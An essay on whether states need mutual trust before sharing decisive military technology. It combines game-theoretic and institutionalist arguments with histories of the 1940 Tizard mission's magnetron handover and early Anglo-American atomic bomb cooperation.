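# Do States Need to Trust Each Other Before They Share a Decisive Technology?

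## What trust means between states, and what verification can replace

States usually develop their most important military technology alone and in secret, but they sometimes share it. Britain gave the United States its radar secrets in 1940, while the Americans were still neutral, and scientists from both countries later worked together on the atomic bomb. Political scientists disagree about what makes such cooperation possible. Some hold that governments must already trust each other before they will make binding commitments or share anything, while others hold that a shared interest and a good system of checks are enough, even between states that think badly of each other. The disagreement matters most for a decisive technology, one that could settle a war or shift the balance of power between major states, because a government that misjudges its partner may be unable to correct the mistake.

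How much trust states need depends largely on what they propose to do. In an exchange, they give each other information or equipment while running separate programmes. In a joint project, they pool people, money or facilities in one programme under shared rules, as Britain and the United States committed to do for atomic research in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In a restraint agreement, they promise not to build, test or use something. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, centred on such a promise.

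Verification means checking, by inspection, sensors or records, that a partner does what it promised. It suits restraint agreements best. An inspector can count missiles or seal a reactor, and a state that catches its partner cheating early can restart its own programme, having lost mainly time. Inspection can't take back knowledge that a foreign engineer has already learned. In an exchange, it can confirm that the partner delivered the blueprints it owed, but not that ten years later the partner will still be keeping the blueprints it received secret from a third country. Partners in a joint project share a laboratory, so they see much of each other's work without inspectors, but each also has more to lose if the other leaves. *Governing Opportunism in International Armaments Collaboration*, a management study of joint arms ventures, lists shirking, holding up the work and "technology poaching"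 (the illicit collection of each other's proprietary knowledge) as the usual ways partners harm each other. Because courts offer little help when the stolen knowledge is a defence secret, the study treats trust as central to such alliances, though not as the only thing that holds them together.

### What people call trust

Trust between states can mean several things, and in practice one can exist without the others. One is a personal tie, such as that between two leaders who have met often or physicists who trained at the same institute. Such ties help people pass messages and get a hearing. But ties between leaders end when one loses office, and a scientist's good opinion of a colleague abroad does not settle what either government will release. Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, note that recent scholarship has focused on trust between leaders, which they distinguish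 from confidence in the international system itself.

Another form of trust is the habit of working together, which is sustained by liaison offices, common classification rules and the memory of agreements kept. It mainly saves effort, because partners who have found each other reliable no longer check everything. This makes the work faster but leaves them open to betrayal later.

Finally, trust can mean a judgement about what the partner wants. In *Before Hegemony*, a study of American policy towards the League of Nations and the United Nations, the political scientist Brian Rathbun (2011) describes it as the belief that another "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting and suckering others". In the strict sense, a state trusts its partner when it believes that the partner would rather cooperate than exploit it, and believes this strongly enough to act on it while exposed to harm. A government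 that speaks warmly of an ally but refuses to share its blueprints does not trust it in this sense, and a government with nothing to lose does not need to. Ties and habits are evidence of what a partner wants, but they can be poor evidence, because friendly states can develop rival interests and states with no ties sometimes want the same thing.

### How much trust is enough

Game theory can be used to quantify how strongly a state must expect its partner to cooperate before it will cooperate itself. Suppose two states each choose whether to cooperate. A state receives R if both cooperate, T if only its partner cooperates, P if neither cooperates, and S if it cooperates but its partner does not. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, R is larger than T and P is larger than S. Each state prefers mutual cooperation, but will cooperate only if it expects the other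 to.

Let p be the chance, as one state sees it, that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and refusing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation pays when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is the loss from cooperating with a partner that cheats, and R − T is the gain from cooperating with a willing partner instead of cheating it. When the loss is large and the gain is small, a state has to be nearly certain that its partner will cooperate before it cooperates itself. The following numbers are invented.

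| Situation | R | T | P | S | Lowest p at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 4 | 3 | 2 | −6 | 8/9 (89%) |
| Verification gives early warning and limits the loss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Early warning, and a penalty for the cheater | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/5 (40%) |
| Warning so early that the victim loses nothing | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | −6 | None |

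In this table, verification raises S, because a state that learns of cheating in time can protect itself, and lowers T, because the cheater gains less. Together, these changes reduce how confident a state must be that the other will cooperate, from near-certainty to less than an even chance, without changing either state's opinion of the other.

In the last row, no amount of trust is enough. With T at 5, a state that is certain its partner will cooperate still gets more from cheating (5) than from cooperating (4), and its partner can work this out too. Only a change in the payoffs helps. A penalty that cuts T from 5 to 3 turns this back into an assurance game, though with S still at −6, each side again needs to be 89% sure that the other will cooperate.

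The formula makes the prospects for cooperation look better than they are in one respect. In the formula, p is the chance that the partner will cooperate, which is lower than the chance that it means well, because a well-meaning partner may hold back out of doubts of its own. If a state puts the chance of good intentions at 95%, and the chance that a well-meaning partner will act on them at 90%, p is about 86%, below the 89% in the first row. Two governments that both want the deal can therefore fail to make it. The threshold can also differ between the two sides, since a partner with more secrets, or fewer means of recovering from a betrayal, needs more confidence.

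How much trust a state needs before it holds back depends heavily on S, the payoff for holding back alone, and writers who use the game do not always give that figure enough attention. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) models an American-Chinese race to artificial superintelligence as a trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing while the other holds back, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table matches the paper's text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But the paper also treats being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case for any state, which is hard to reconcile with a payoff only one point below that of a race. If S is −20 instead, the threshold rises to 72%. The paper's payoffs therefore show what sort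 of game Katzke and Futerman think the states are playing, but not how much trust restraint would require.

### Whether trust has to come first

Institutionalists, the school of Robert Keohane, hold roughly that verification and penalties can reduce the need for trust so far that states can begin with none. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, used microeconomics to ask why states would want international regimes, which are standing rules and procedures for a particular area of their relations. In the institutionalist account, which Rathbun sets out before attacking it, institutions lengthen the "shadow of the future", link one issue to another and monitor what members do. A state that cheats then loses later bargains, which lowers T, and its partners learn of the cheating sooner, which raises S. States' confidence in each other follows from these incentives. Keohane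 and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, defended the approach against John Mearsheimer, a realist who thought institutions mattered far less.

Rathbun objects that states must first build the institution, and that joining one is already a risk, which leaves unexplained how states that distrust each other come to sign. Rathbun also points out that if distrust drove states into strong institutions, members of the European Union ought to distrust one another more than other states do. *Before Hegemony* offers generalized trust as the explanation, meaning a person's belief that others are on the whole trustworthy, which does not depend on information about any particular partner. Woodrow Wilson is the leading example. The League covenant he brought back from Paris committed members to automatic economic sanctions and to a moral obligation to defend any victim of attack,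 at a time when the United States could have looked after itself. Other American politicians in the same position, with the same information, did not want these commitments. Rathbun attributes the split to their differing dispositions, using statements, expressed fears of being cheated, and voting records on domestic questions as rough measures. Rathbun's *Trust in International Cooperation* makes the same case at book length, arguing that trust comes before international organisations rather than resulting from them.

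This argument is a serious challenge to the institutionalists, but it applies only partly to shared technology. Wilson was asking Americans for an open-ended promise to defend unknown victims against unknown aggressors. A government that shares a weapon design deals with a named partner over a known object, and can ask for something in return right away. Generalized trust also cannot explain why a government shares with one ally and refuses another. Rathbun's category of particularized trust fits that case better. It rests on a shared identity with a specific partner, and less trusting people tend to fall back on it. Rathbun also makes an exception for states with identical preferences, such as a mutual interest in fighting a common enemy. Reciprocity plays no part there, and "trust is not an issue". That seems right about the fighting but too quick about the technology, because the ally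 still has the blueprints after the enemy surrenders.

Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that suspicious states can build trust through costly signals, gestures that involve more risk or sacrifice than a state with bad intentions would accept. His central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. They can be expected to be more willing because, although both kinds of state lose if their partner exploits them, only the untrustworthy one also gives up a gain by cooperating. Kydd's example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s took a series of steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist leader would have avoided.

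The opening step has to be the right size. If the stakes are trivial, a hostile state will also cooperate, in order to set up a bigger betrayal later, so its partner learns little from the gesture. If the stakes are too high, even a well-meaning state will not take the risk. In Kydd's model, there is a range between these extremes in which only well-meaning states cooperate, however low trust is at the outset, though lower trust calls for a smaller first step.

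Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a Purdue University laboratory. A computer secretly made each player either "benign", with assurance-game payoffs, or "hostile", with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Players learned only the odds that their partner was benign: one in three, one in two, or two in three. Each pair played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second. Given the second-round payoffs, which ran from nothing to a dollar, a benign player should cooperate only if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. At odds of one in three, benign players therefore began with too little trust to cooperate in the second round unless the first round raised it.

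The experiment showed clear evidence of Kydd's mechanism. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and partners adjusted their beliefs accordingly. Pairs of benign players ended in mutual cooperation most often after an opening round of middling stakes. But low initial trust reduced cooperation much more than the model predicts. At odds of one in three, benign pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where the mechanism should have worked best. Students playing for a dollar, unable to talk to each other, are a weak guide to how cabinets behave. Governments have intelligence services and years of dealings to draw on, and far more to lose. Still, the experiment tested the theory under close to ideal conditions, so the shortfall is evidence against the strong claim that initial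 mistrust makes no difference.

For a decisive technology, Kydd's route also requires that the states be able to share it in parts. A government can then hand over one component and wait to see what its partner does. If a single disclosure would give away the whole idea, the government can't start with a small step.

These positions differ less in practice than they do in the literature. Berzins (2004), in *The Puzzle of Trust in International Relations*, a study of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, argues that states create trust by monitoring each other to protect their own interests while also cultivating shared goals and institutions. If so, a government can press for inspections without insulting its partner, and can work on the relationship at the same time.

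### The price of inspection

The strongest claim for verification comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which argues that with sufficient monitoring a state would detect cheating at once and respond, so that "there is no need for trust". This is the fourth row of the table above. If the victim of cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never signed, S equals P, and a state can cooperate with a partner it believes to be untrustworthy. Why, then, do states sign so few arms control agreements?

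Their answer begins with what it takes to deter a cheat. In each period a state could arm in secret at a cost k, with a chance λ of success. If it fails, monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ; if it succeeds, everyone finds out anyway. Let Q be the most that the other side can offer as a reward for good behaviour, G the gain from arming successfully compared with being punished, and δ the weight that states put on the next period. The state keeps its promise when

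δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))Q ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If cheating can succeed quickly (a high λ) or would change the balance of power a great deal (a high G), monitoring has to be better. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes spies and satellites provide enough information to meet it, and the two sides can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise the state making the promise has to give the other side more access.

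Inspection good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets useful to an enemy, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the gates are and what else is on the base. This limits how much the inspected state can reveal. If it reveals too much, the other side would do better to use the information, by attacking or by arming against it, than to keep the bargain. A deal with inspections is possible only if the transparency it requires falls below that limit. Without this trade-off, the two sides in the model could always strike a deal, however tempting the weapon.

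Iraq is the most telling of these cases. Its government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would exploit the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Governments that are cheating also complain that inspectors are spies, so such complaints usually prove little, but Iraq's fear is much easier to believe because the weapons turned out not to exist. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for comprehensive arms limits because they might have revealed British weaknesses, while France, fearing Germany, insisted on them. The powers did manage to limit the building of capital ships, which spies could count. Similarly, most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in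 the rare situations where both judged the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing weaknesses to be mild.

How much inspections expose a state's military secrets depends on the technology and on the state. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring every military base. The final assembly of a weapon is small and quick, and could take place at any of those bases. A country with a free press and privately owned plants reveals less by admitting inspectors than one whose army runs the factories and helps keep the regime in power. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, makes the problem worse because permitted and forbidden activity look alike. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states are reluctant to limit such technology because they want its civilian benefits. New sensors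 do not necessarily help either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence may collect more military intelligence along with more evidence of compliance.

Coe and Vaynman write about promises not to arm. Sharing a technology reverses their problem, because states in an exchange or a joint project intend to reveal something and must find a way to reveal only that. One solution is a black-box arrangement, in which a partner may use equipment or its output without access to how it works. This lowers exposure directly, much as early warning does in a restraint agreement, and does not require the supplier to have a better opinion of its partner. But a partner that cannot see how the technology works cannot repair, improve or check it, and has to rely on the supplier to do so.

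### Six conditions for comparing cases

The historical record doesn't list each state's payoffs, but a historian can establish circumstances that shift the payoffs, or the belief p, in a known direction.

| Condition | What to ask | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Common threat | Do the partners fear the same enemy, and for how long? | Raises R and makes betrayal less attractive, while it lasts |
| Complementary assets | Does each hold something the other needs, such as a design, factories, money or raw material? | Raises R |
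| Exposure | What does each stand to lose if its partner cheats, leaks or leaves? | Lowers S |
| Outside option | What can each achieve alone if cooperation fails? | Raises P, and with it the confidence a state requires |
| Verification | Can each check the other's promises without learning secrets it should not have? | Raises S and lowers T |
| Earlier ties | Had the partners worked together before, and kept their bargains? | Raises p |

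The conditions change over time. A state that joins a project for its partner's knowledge has better alternatives to the partnership once it has acquired that knowledge, so a bargain that suited both sides when they signed it may suit only one of them two years later. The conditions also conflict, because the assets that make a partner worth having are often the secrets it least wants to lose.

Earlier ties are the condition in dispute. A single clear case of states starting a joint project on a decisive technology without a close and trusting relationship would refute the claim that such a relationship is strictly necessary. Testing the weaker claim, that ties make sharing quicker or let states manage with fewer safeguards, requires comparing cases in which the other five conditions were similar. Both tests need evidence of whether the states trusted each other before they agreed to begin,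 because allies who have spent four years in the same laboratories usually trust each other by the end, whether or not they did at the start.

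## Radar: Britain gives its secrets to a neutral United States, 1940

Britain and the United States were on good terms before 1940, but they weren't allies and didn't routinely share military secrets. Between the wars their navies competed and told each other little, although the rivalry had eased by September 1939. American staff officers had also written War Plan Red, under which American forces would attack Canada in a war with the British Empire. Staffs plan for many wars they don't expect, so the plan is weak evidence of hostility.

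Money had caused more bad feeling. Britain had borrowed about $4 billion from the American government during the First World War, and had paid back about $2 billion, including interest, when it stopped paying in 1933. The following year Congress passed the Johnson Act, which barred loans to governments in default. In June 1939 a New York bank cited the act when it refused the British government short-term credit to buy fire hose. Once war began, the Neutrality Act stopped arms sales to Britain. Congress lifted the embargo in November, but the British still had to pay cash and carry the goods in their own ships. Lord Lothian, the British ambassador, reported that autumn that nine out of ten Americans wanted the Allies to win, but that just as many wanted to stay out of the war.

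Yet few pairs of states had closer contacts. British and American scientists shared a language, trained at each other's universities and often knew each other. The two countries' official aeronautical research bodies had exchanged information since the First World War. When President Franklin Roosevelt asked in July 1939 to use ports in Trinidad, Saint Lucia and Bermuda for a naval patrol, Britain agreed within weeks. From that November, Arthur Purvis, who ran British purchasing in the United States, worked closely with Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau. Morgenthau later wrote that he had trusted Purvis more than any other British representative.

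None of this got Britain the Norden bombsight, a device for accurate high-altitude bombing that the American services guarded closely. The British air attaché began asking for it in May 1938, offering data on British equipment in return. Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, wrote to Roosevelt about it in August 1939. In December Lothian offered to exchange Asdic, the British apparatus for detecting submarines, for the bombsight. The offer was fair and Roosevelt was friendly to Britain, but he put Lothian off, saying that Germany might get hold of the sight.

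### The decision to share

The idea of offering the Americans everything came from scientists. Henry Tizard, whose committee had driven the development of British air-defence radar, backed a proposal to send the physiologist A. V. Hill to Washington, nominally as an adviser to the air attaché. Hill found American scientists eager to help but bound by the secrecy rules of their Army and Navy. He concluded that only a formal offer of complete exchange would get round those rules, and well-placed people assured him that Roosevelt would accept one. Lothian cabled London for permission to make the offer. Hill waited seven weeks without an answer.

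At this stage the Foreign Office was more indifferent than opposed, but Robert Watson-Watt, who had pioneered British radar, and Winston Churchill, who became Prime Minister in May, both objected to simply giving the secrets away. *World War II British scientific establishment*, an online history, quotes a letter in which Hill told Tizard, "We are fooling ourselves if we put any trust in secrecy." He had a point, since British departments were already sharing secrets deliberately. The War Office, for example, had told American officers about all the equipment it had in production.

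Germany's defeat of France in June made the question urgent. On 30 June London instructed Lothian to tell the Americans that Britain must look to them for aircraft, munitions and raw materials "on an altogether larger scale than hitherto" (quoted in a footnote to *Mr S. M. Bruce, High Commissioner in London* (1940), an Australian diplomatic cable). On 8 July Lothian sent Roosevelt a memorandum proposing a broad exchange of secret technical information (Benson, *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*). The same day Vannevar Bush, who headed a new civilian committee for weapons research, met the British attachés. Roosevelt's Cabinet endorsed the exchange on 11 July, and Washington formally accepted on 29 July.

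In mid-July Churchill was still in no hurry to hand over secrets before the United States was much nearer to war, because he expected anything the American services learned to reach Berlin. He gave way within weeks and approved broad terms. Tizard was to help the American armed forces "to reach the highest level of technical efficiency". He was also to ask for American secrets, but not to bargain with British ones.

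Tizard flew out in August. The rest of his mission followed by ship, with a locked metal box of documents and a single magnetron, and the whole party was in Washington by 12 September. The mission also brought, among many other things, early British findings on a uranium bomb.

### What the magnetron did

Radar measures the distance to an object by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. Finding the object's direction requires a narrow beam. The width of a beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. British airborne sets in 1940 worked at about 1.5 metres. At that wavelength, the beam from an antenna 75 centimetres across, about the largest that fits in the nose of a fighter, would have been about 140 degrees wide. At 10 centimetres, the same antenna gives a beam of about 9 degrees. With a 10-centimetre set, a night fighter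 could pick out a bomber, and a patrol aircraft could find a surfaced submarine in the dark.

British, German and American engineers all understood this, but none had a strong enough transmitter. The best American source, a tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, a copper block with a ring of hollows around a central cathode. A magnet bends the path of electrons leaving the cathode so that they sweep past the mouths of the hollows. This makes the hollows resonate, somewhat as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. The size of the hollows sets the wavelength. Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the British sample that autumn and measured an output of about 15 kilowatts.

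Britain could make magnetrons, but far fewer than it needed. Engineers at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, a British firm unrelated to its American namesake, first heard of the device in April. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, they turned Randall and Boot's laboratory apparatus into a sealed valve with a permanent magnet, tested a prototype on 29 June, and had to build the early magnetrons in their own laboratories because there was no time to move production to a factory. A working radar also needed receivers, antennas and displays, and physicists to fit them together, but Britain's physicists were already busy with the radar sets it was using in the war.

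The secret was also likely to lose value if Britain kept it to itself. According to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019), inventors in France, Russia and Japan had built cavity magnetrons earlier, although nobody had pursued them. In the summer of 1940 Britain had a lead that might last a year or two.

### What each side held back

The British hesitated at the first meetings, as Brittain (1985) notes in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, and each side probed the other to avoid giving away too much for nothing. On 19 September, at a Washington hotel, the British described a warning radar they thought was unique and learned that the US Navy had an almost identical one. The Americans then admitted that their own work at 10 centimetres had stalled for lack of transmitter power. At that point the radar scientist Edward Bowen and the physicist John Cockcroft brought out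 the magnetron, and the tension eased.

Bell's engineers still needed help from the British after the handover. They X-rayed the magnetron and found eight hollows where the British drawings showed six. They cabled GEC, whose designer explained that he had varied the number in the last of a batch of twelve and had no time to correct the drawings, so Bell worked from the magnetron itself.

The Americans gave a good deal in return, but not the Norden bombsight. Roosevelt held that he could release it once somebody showed that the Germans or the British had one as good. An unsigned British memorandum, *Request for US to supply the British with Norden bombing sights* (1940), argued from the accuracy of German high-altitude raids that Germany must have a comparable sight, and asked for at least the Norden's stabilising element. Tizard settled for the Norden's external dimensions, so that British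 bombers could carry it if Washington ever relented. At the end of September the Americans released a rival sight made by Sperry, and British interest in the Norden faded. The US Navy was still refusing to release the Norden a few days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then a witness in an American spy trial had stated that agents sold the Norden drawings to Germany in 1938, which, if true, meant that the refusal had kept the sight from Britain but not from Germany.

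Britain was less open than its instructions to Tizard imply. It did not tell the Americans that it was reading messages enciphered on the German Enigma machine. The jet engine was on Tizard's list, but he told Bush little more than that the British were serious about it, and Bush believed Tizard did not know the details. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the American air forces, was shocked to learn in the spring of 1941 that Britain had a jet engine almost ready to fly.

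### From one magnetron to a laboratory of 4,000

Bush's committee, the National Defense Research Committee, had no power to run laboratories, so it paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to set one up. Its name, the Radiation Laboratory, was meant to suggest nuclear physics. The laboratory followed the Tizard mission's advice on what to study and what sort of site to choose. Bowen stayed on to work there and drafted the specification for its first project, a radar for night fighters.

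| Radiation Laboratory | Figure |
|---|---|
| First contract, October 1940 | $455,000 |
| Staff, mid-December 1940 | about 30 physicists |
| Staff, end of 1941 | 450 |
| Staff, end of 1943 | 2,700 |
| Staff, August 1945 | 3,897 |
| Total value of contracts | $106.8 million |
| Radar sets designed | about 150 |

Equipment designed there accounted for nearly half of American wartime spending on radar, or about $1.35 billion. It included the SCR-584, which aimed anti-aircraft guns at German flying bombs over England, and H2X, which let bombers find targets through cloud. Bell made its first 30 magnetrons in October 1940, and American factories had made more than a million by the end of the war.

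*The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) quotes the American official historian James Phinney Baxter, who called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". Baxter was praising a foreign contribution to his own country's effort, so national pride can't explain the compliment. But Germany's main bombing campaign against Britain was largely over before the new radar sets were in production, and they mattered most from 1943, against submarines and in the bombing of Germany. Some of the laboratory's work, such as the long-range navigation system LORAN, did not use microwaves and owed more to the physicists the magnetron had brought together than to the magnetron itself.

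### A gift or a purchase

British leaders could describe the mission as an act of trust. Tizard had asked for no promises in advance, and late in 1940 the War Cabinet told Lothian that it wished to deal with the Americans on a "basis of complete trust". WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) and Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission* instead describe a trade, in which Britain offered secrets in exchange for the use of American industry.

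The trade explains the timing better. Ties between the two countries were much the same in June 1940 as they had been earlier that spring, when London left Hill waiting for an answer. But Britain's alternatives to a deal had become worse, because it had lost its main ally and most of its army's equipment and was running out of dollars. The lists that British departments drew up for Tizard also support this explanation. The departments made vague requests for American secrets and were more interested in what American factories might make.

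With the invented payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = −6), a state had to be 89% sure of its partner before sharing. Suppose that the fall of France cut P, the payoff if neither side shares, from 2 to −5. Britain would then need to be only 50% sure. T, the payoff for holding back while the Americans share, might also fall to 0, because American factories couldn't build British devices without the designs. That would lower the threshold of trust to 20%, so Britain could share even if it doubted that the Americans would.

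Britain made a gift rather than a bargain because barter had already failed over the Norden bombsight, and because Roosevelt could not promise what Britain wanted most. It wanted American production and, eventually, American entry into the war, but 1940 was an election year and the American public wanted to stay out. A gift at least avoided asking Roosevelt for a commitment he would have had to refuse.

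Britain soon returned to bargaining. In December 1940 a committee of British ministers decided that if Britain did not need America to manufacture a device, its willingness to share it should depend on how helpful the Americans were being over supplies. The rule lasted a few weeks. In January Roosevelt sent Congress the Lend-Lease Bill, which would let Britain have American equipment without paying cash, and Britain dropped every restriction except those on imminent operations and on immature devices or ideas. Even the instruction about "complete trust" had included a precaution. Because American offices and factories had looser security than British ones, Britain was to split orders for its most secret equipment among several firms so that none would see the whole.

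That precaution also shows what the two governments feared. Churchill worried that secrets would leak through America to Germany, while the Americans worried that Germany would conquer Britain and capture American secrets there. Neither fear was about the partner's intentions, so trust in the strict sense could not have removed it. Even if Roosevelt had trusted Churchill completely, he could still have wanted to keep the Norden bombsight out of Britain in case Germany invaded.

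### What the gift changed

The mission was a weaker costly signal, in Kydd's sense, than its reputation suggests, because in the summer of 1940 almost any British government, however selfish, had reason to hand over the magnetron. The Americans could infer that Britain was desperate and wanted them in the war, but they already knew both. They could infer little about how Britain would behave once the danger had passed.

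The gift was much better evidence of what Britain had to offer. The US Army and Navy had each authorised disclosures to the mission that September while expecting "little to learn" from British radar, and one afternoon with the magnetron changed that expectation. Bell could measure the output itself, so the Americans did not have to take Britain's word for it. Tizard reported that they were deeply impressed and matched British frankness with their own. He had an interest in calling his mission a success, but American actions over the next year support his account.

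In January 1941 Britain opened a permanent scientific office in Washington, and Bush's organisation soon had a counterpart in London. That month, according to the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *British United States Technical Conversations* (1941), Brigadier-General Raymond Lee, the American military attaché, suggested agreeing in advance how the two forces would liaise "if and when" the United States entered the war. He advised against calling the liaison bodies "missions", because Americans understood a mission to be a group that came to be instructed. On 26 November 1941, less than two weeks before Pearl Harbor, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that a comprehensive scheme for exchanging scientific information was in operation (Hansard). Private companies were harder to persuade, and American chemical manufacturers never gave the British office the process information it wanted,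 despite sustained efforts to get it.

All this was exchange between separate programmes. Joint work on radar came later, on the vital problem of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Each country had its own identification system, and the two did not work well together. The British held trials of theirs in Wales in September 1941, partly for the Americans' benefit, and in July 1942 the Americans adopted it for both countries' forces. When the Americans began designing a successor, they proposed an international group, and British scientists joined it at the US Naval Research Laboratory late in 1942. This was the first combined British-American research effort in radio, two years after Tizard's visit. By then the two countries were fighting the same enemies with aircraft that had to recognise each other. That was probably reason enough for a joint project, but the scientists who ran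 it had also been visiting each other's laboratories since 1940.

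## The atomic bomb: from a missed joint project to the Quebec Agreement, 1941–1945

While British and American engineers were setting up their joint radar group in late 1942, cooperation on the atomic bomb was breaking down. A year earlier Roosevelt had suggested working on it jointly, but Britain, which was then ahead, had not taken up the suggestion. Now the Americans were ahead, and their officials wanted to tell the British as little as possible. The quarrel lasted until August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement and British scientists began to join the American programme. Both leaders were in office throughout, which makes it easier to judge how much their friendship affected the outcome.

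### Britain's lead and Roosevelt's offer

The simplest atomic bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Physicists had assumed a bomb would take tons of it. In a March 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram might be enough. In *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the bomb, Lee (2022) argues that the memorandum gave Britain more influence in its later dealings with the Americans.

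A committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, began work that April. Its final report, in July 1941, concluded that a bomb was feasible but very costly. The committee thought a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and would probably be decisive (Kimball 2007, *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*). Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft that month, only days after an American review of the subject had disappointed Bush (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

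Some British scientists wanted the Americans to do more with the report. Mark Oliphant, head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August, officially to discuss radar. He took the British findings to leading American physicists and told one of them, Robert Oppenheimer, that he was acting "as an individual and without any official status".

According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Bush briefed Roosevelt on the British work on 9 October 1941, and the President asked him to draft a letter to the British. The letter went to Churchill two days later and proposed that they discuss the subject so that larger efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". According to Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, the American scientist who delivered the letter also offered to have the United States pay for research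 and development. Roosevelt and Bush had agreed that Canada would be the best place for a joint project, partly because the United States was still neutral.

Historians disagree about how Churchill replied. Kimball writes that Churchill accepted in December, while Lee writes that he sent a cool message two months late, saying he was considering the matter. Villa writes that he never answered this letter. None of them thinks a joint project followed.

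British leaders held back mainly because they did not want to share such a powerful weapon. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, reached this conclusion, and Villa adds that the Americans had guessed this. The Americans had a draft of the MAUD report, which discussed the possibility that Britain might keep control of the bomb by excluding them. Churchill had just become the first national leader to approve a bomb programme. His advisers remembered that American policy had been unreliable before, and in August 1941 they considered building the plants in Canada with components from American firms. That would have let Britain use American industry without giving the American government a say over the bomb.

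Britain had treated the magnetron differently a year earlier because it was desperate for American production and its lead in radar would soon disappear. By October 1941 Germany had turned its army on the Soviet Union, and the bomb was at least two years away, so it seemed Britain would lose little by waiting. The British may have judged Roosevelt's intentions correctly, but they misjudged their ability to build the bomb alone. They were proposing to build enormous plants with an industry already at full capacity, while the United States had money, factories and land to spare. Lee counts the cool reply among Churchill's graver errors.

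### The Americans pull ahead

In December 1941 the officials overseeing the American work agreed that the President would handle relations with other countries on the subject, and that Bush would handle only technical liaison (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*). Because of this division, Roosevelt could later make promises to Churchill that Bush did not know about. In March 1942 the President told Bush to push the whole programme with regard to time, which was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt (1942), in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). British scientists who visited early that year found the Americans already ahead of them. By April, according to Villa, the Americans had concluded that Britain had rejected their offer and were ready to continue alone.

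Churchill raised the bomb with Roosevelt at the President's home in Hyde Park, New York, in June 1942. He later wrote that he had asked for the two countries to pool their information at once and "work together on equal terms". Kimball believes that they agreed on unrestricted sharing, while Lee believes that Roosevelt had lost interest in an equal partnership. The State Department's historians found no official record of the conversations (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*), so it is impossible to establish what Roosevelt promised, though Churchill acted as though he had a promise.

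Churchill's minister in charge of the British project, Sir John Anderson, warned that unless Britain used its knowledge quickly "we shall be outstripped". But the offer he sent to Washington in August asked for a full partner's share in controlling the American project, when the British effort seemed to the Americans to be collapsing. Bush put off most of Anderson's proposals, though he welcomed a proposed British and Canadian research team in Canada. In September the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

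On 2 December 1942 physicists in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and the Americans prepared to build factories. Twelve days later Conant wrote to Bush, urging him to decide, before construction began in earnest, how much the British should learn. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the letter at length. The Military Policy Committee, the small group under Bush that now ran the project, repeated whole sentences of the letter the next day in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942). The committee put the cost of the programme at about $400 million, of which the project had $85 million so far, and saw a good chance of producing bombs by mid-1945. It also estimated that a chain reaction would need about 15 kilograms of material, far more than Frisch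 and Peierls had thought, which made the plants bigger and more expensive.

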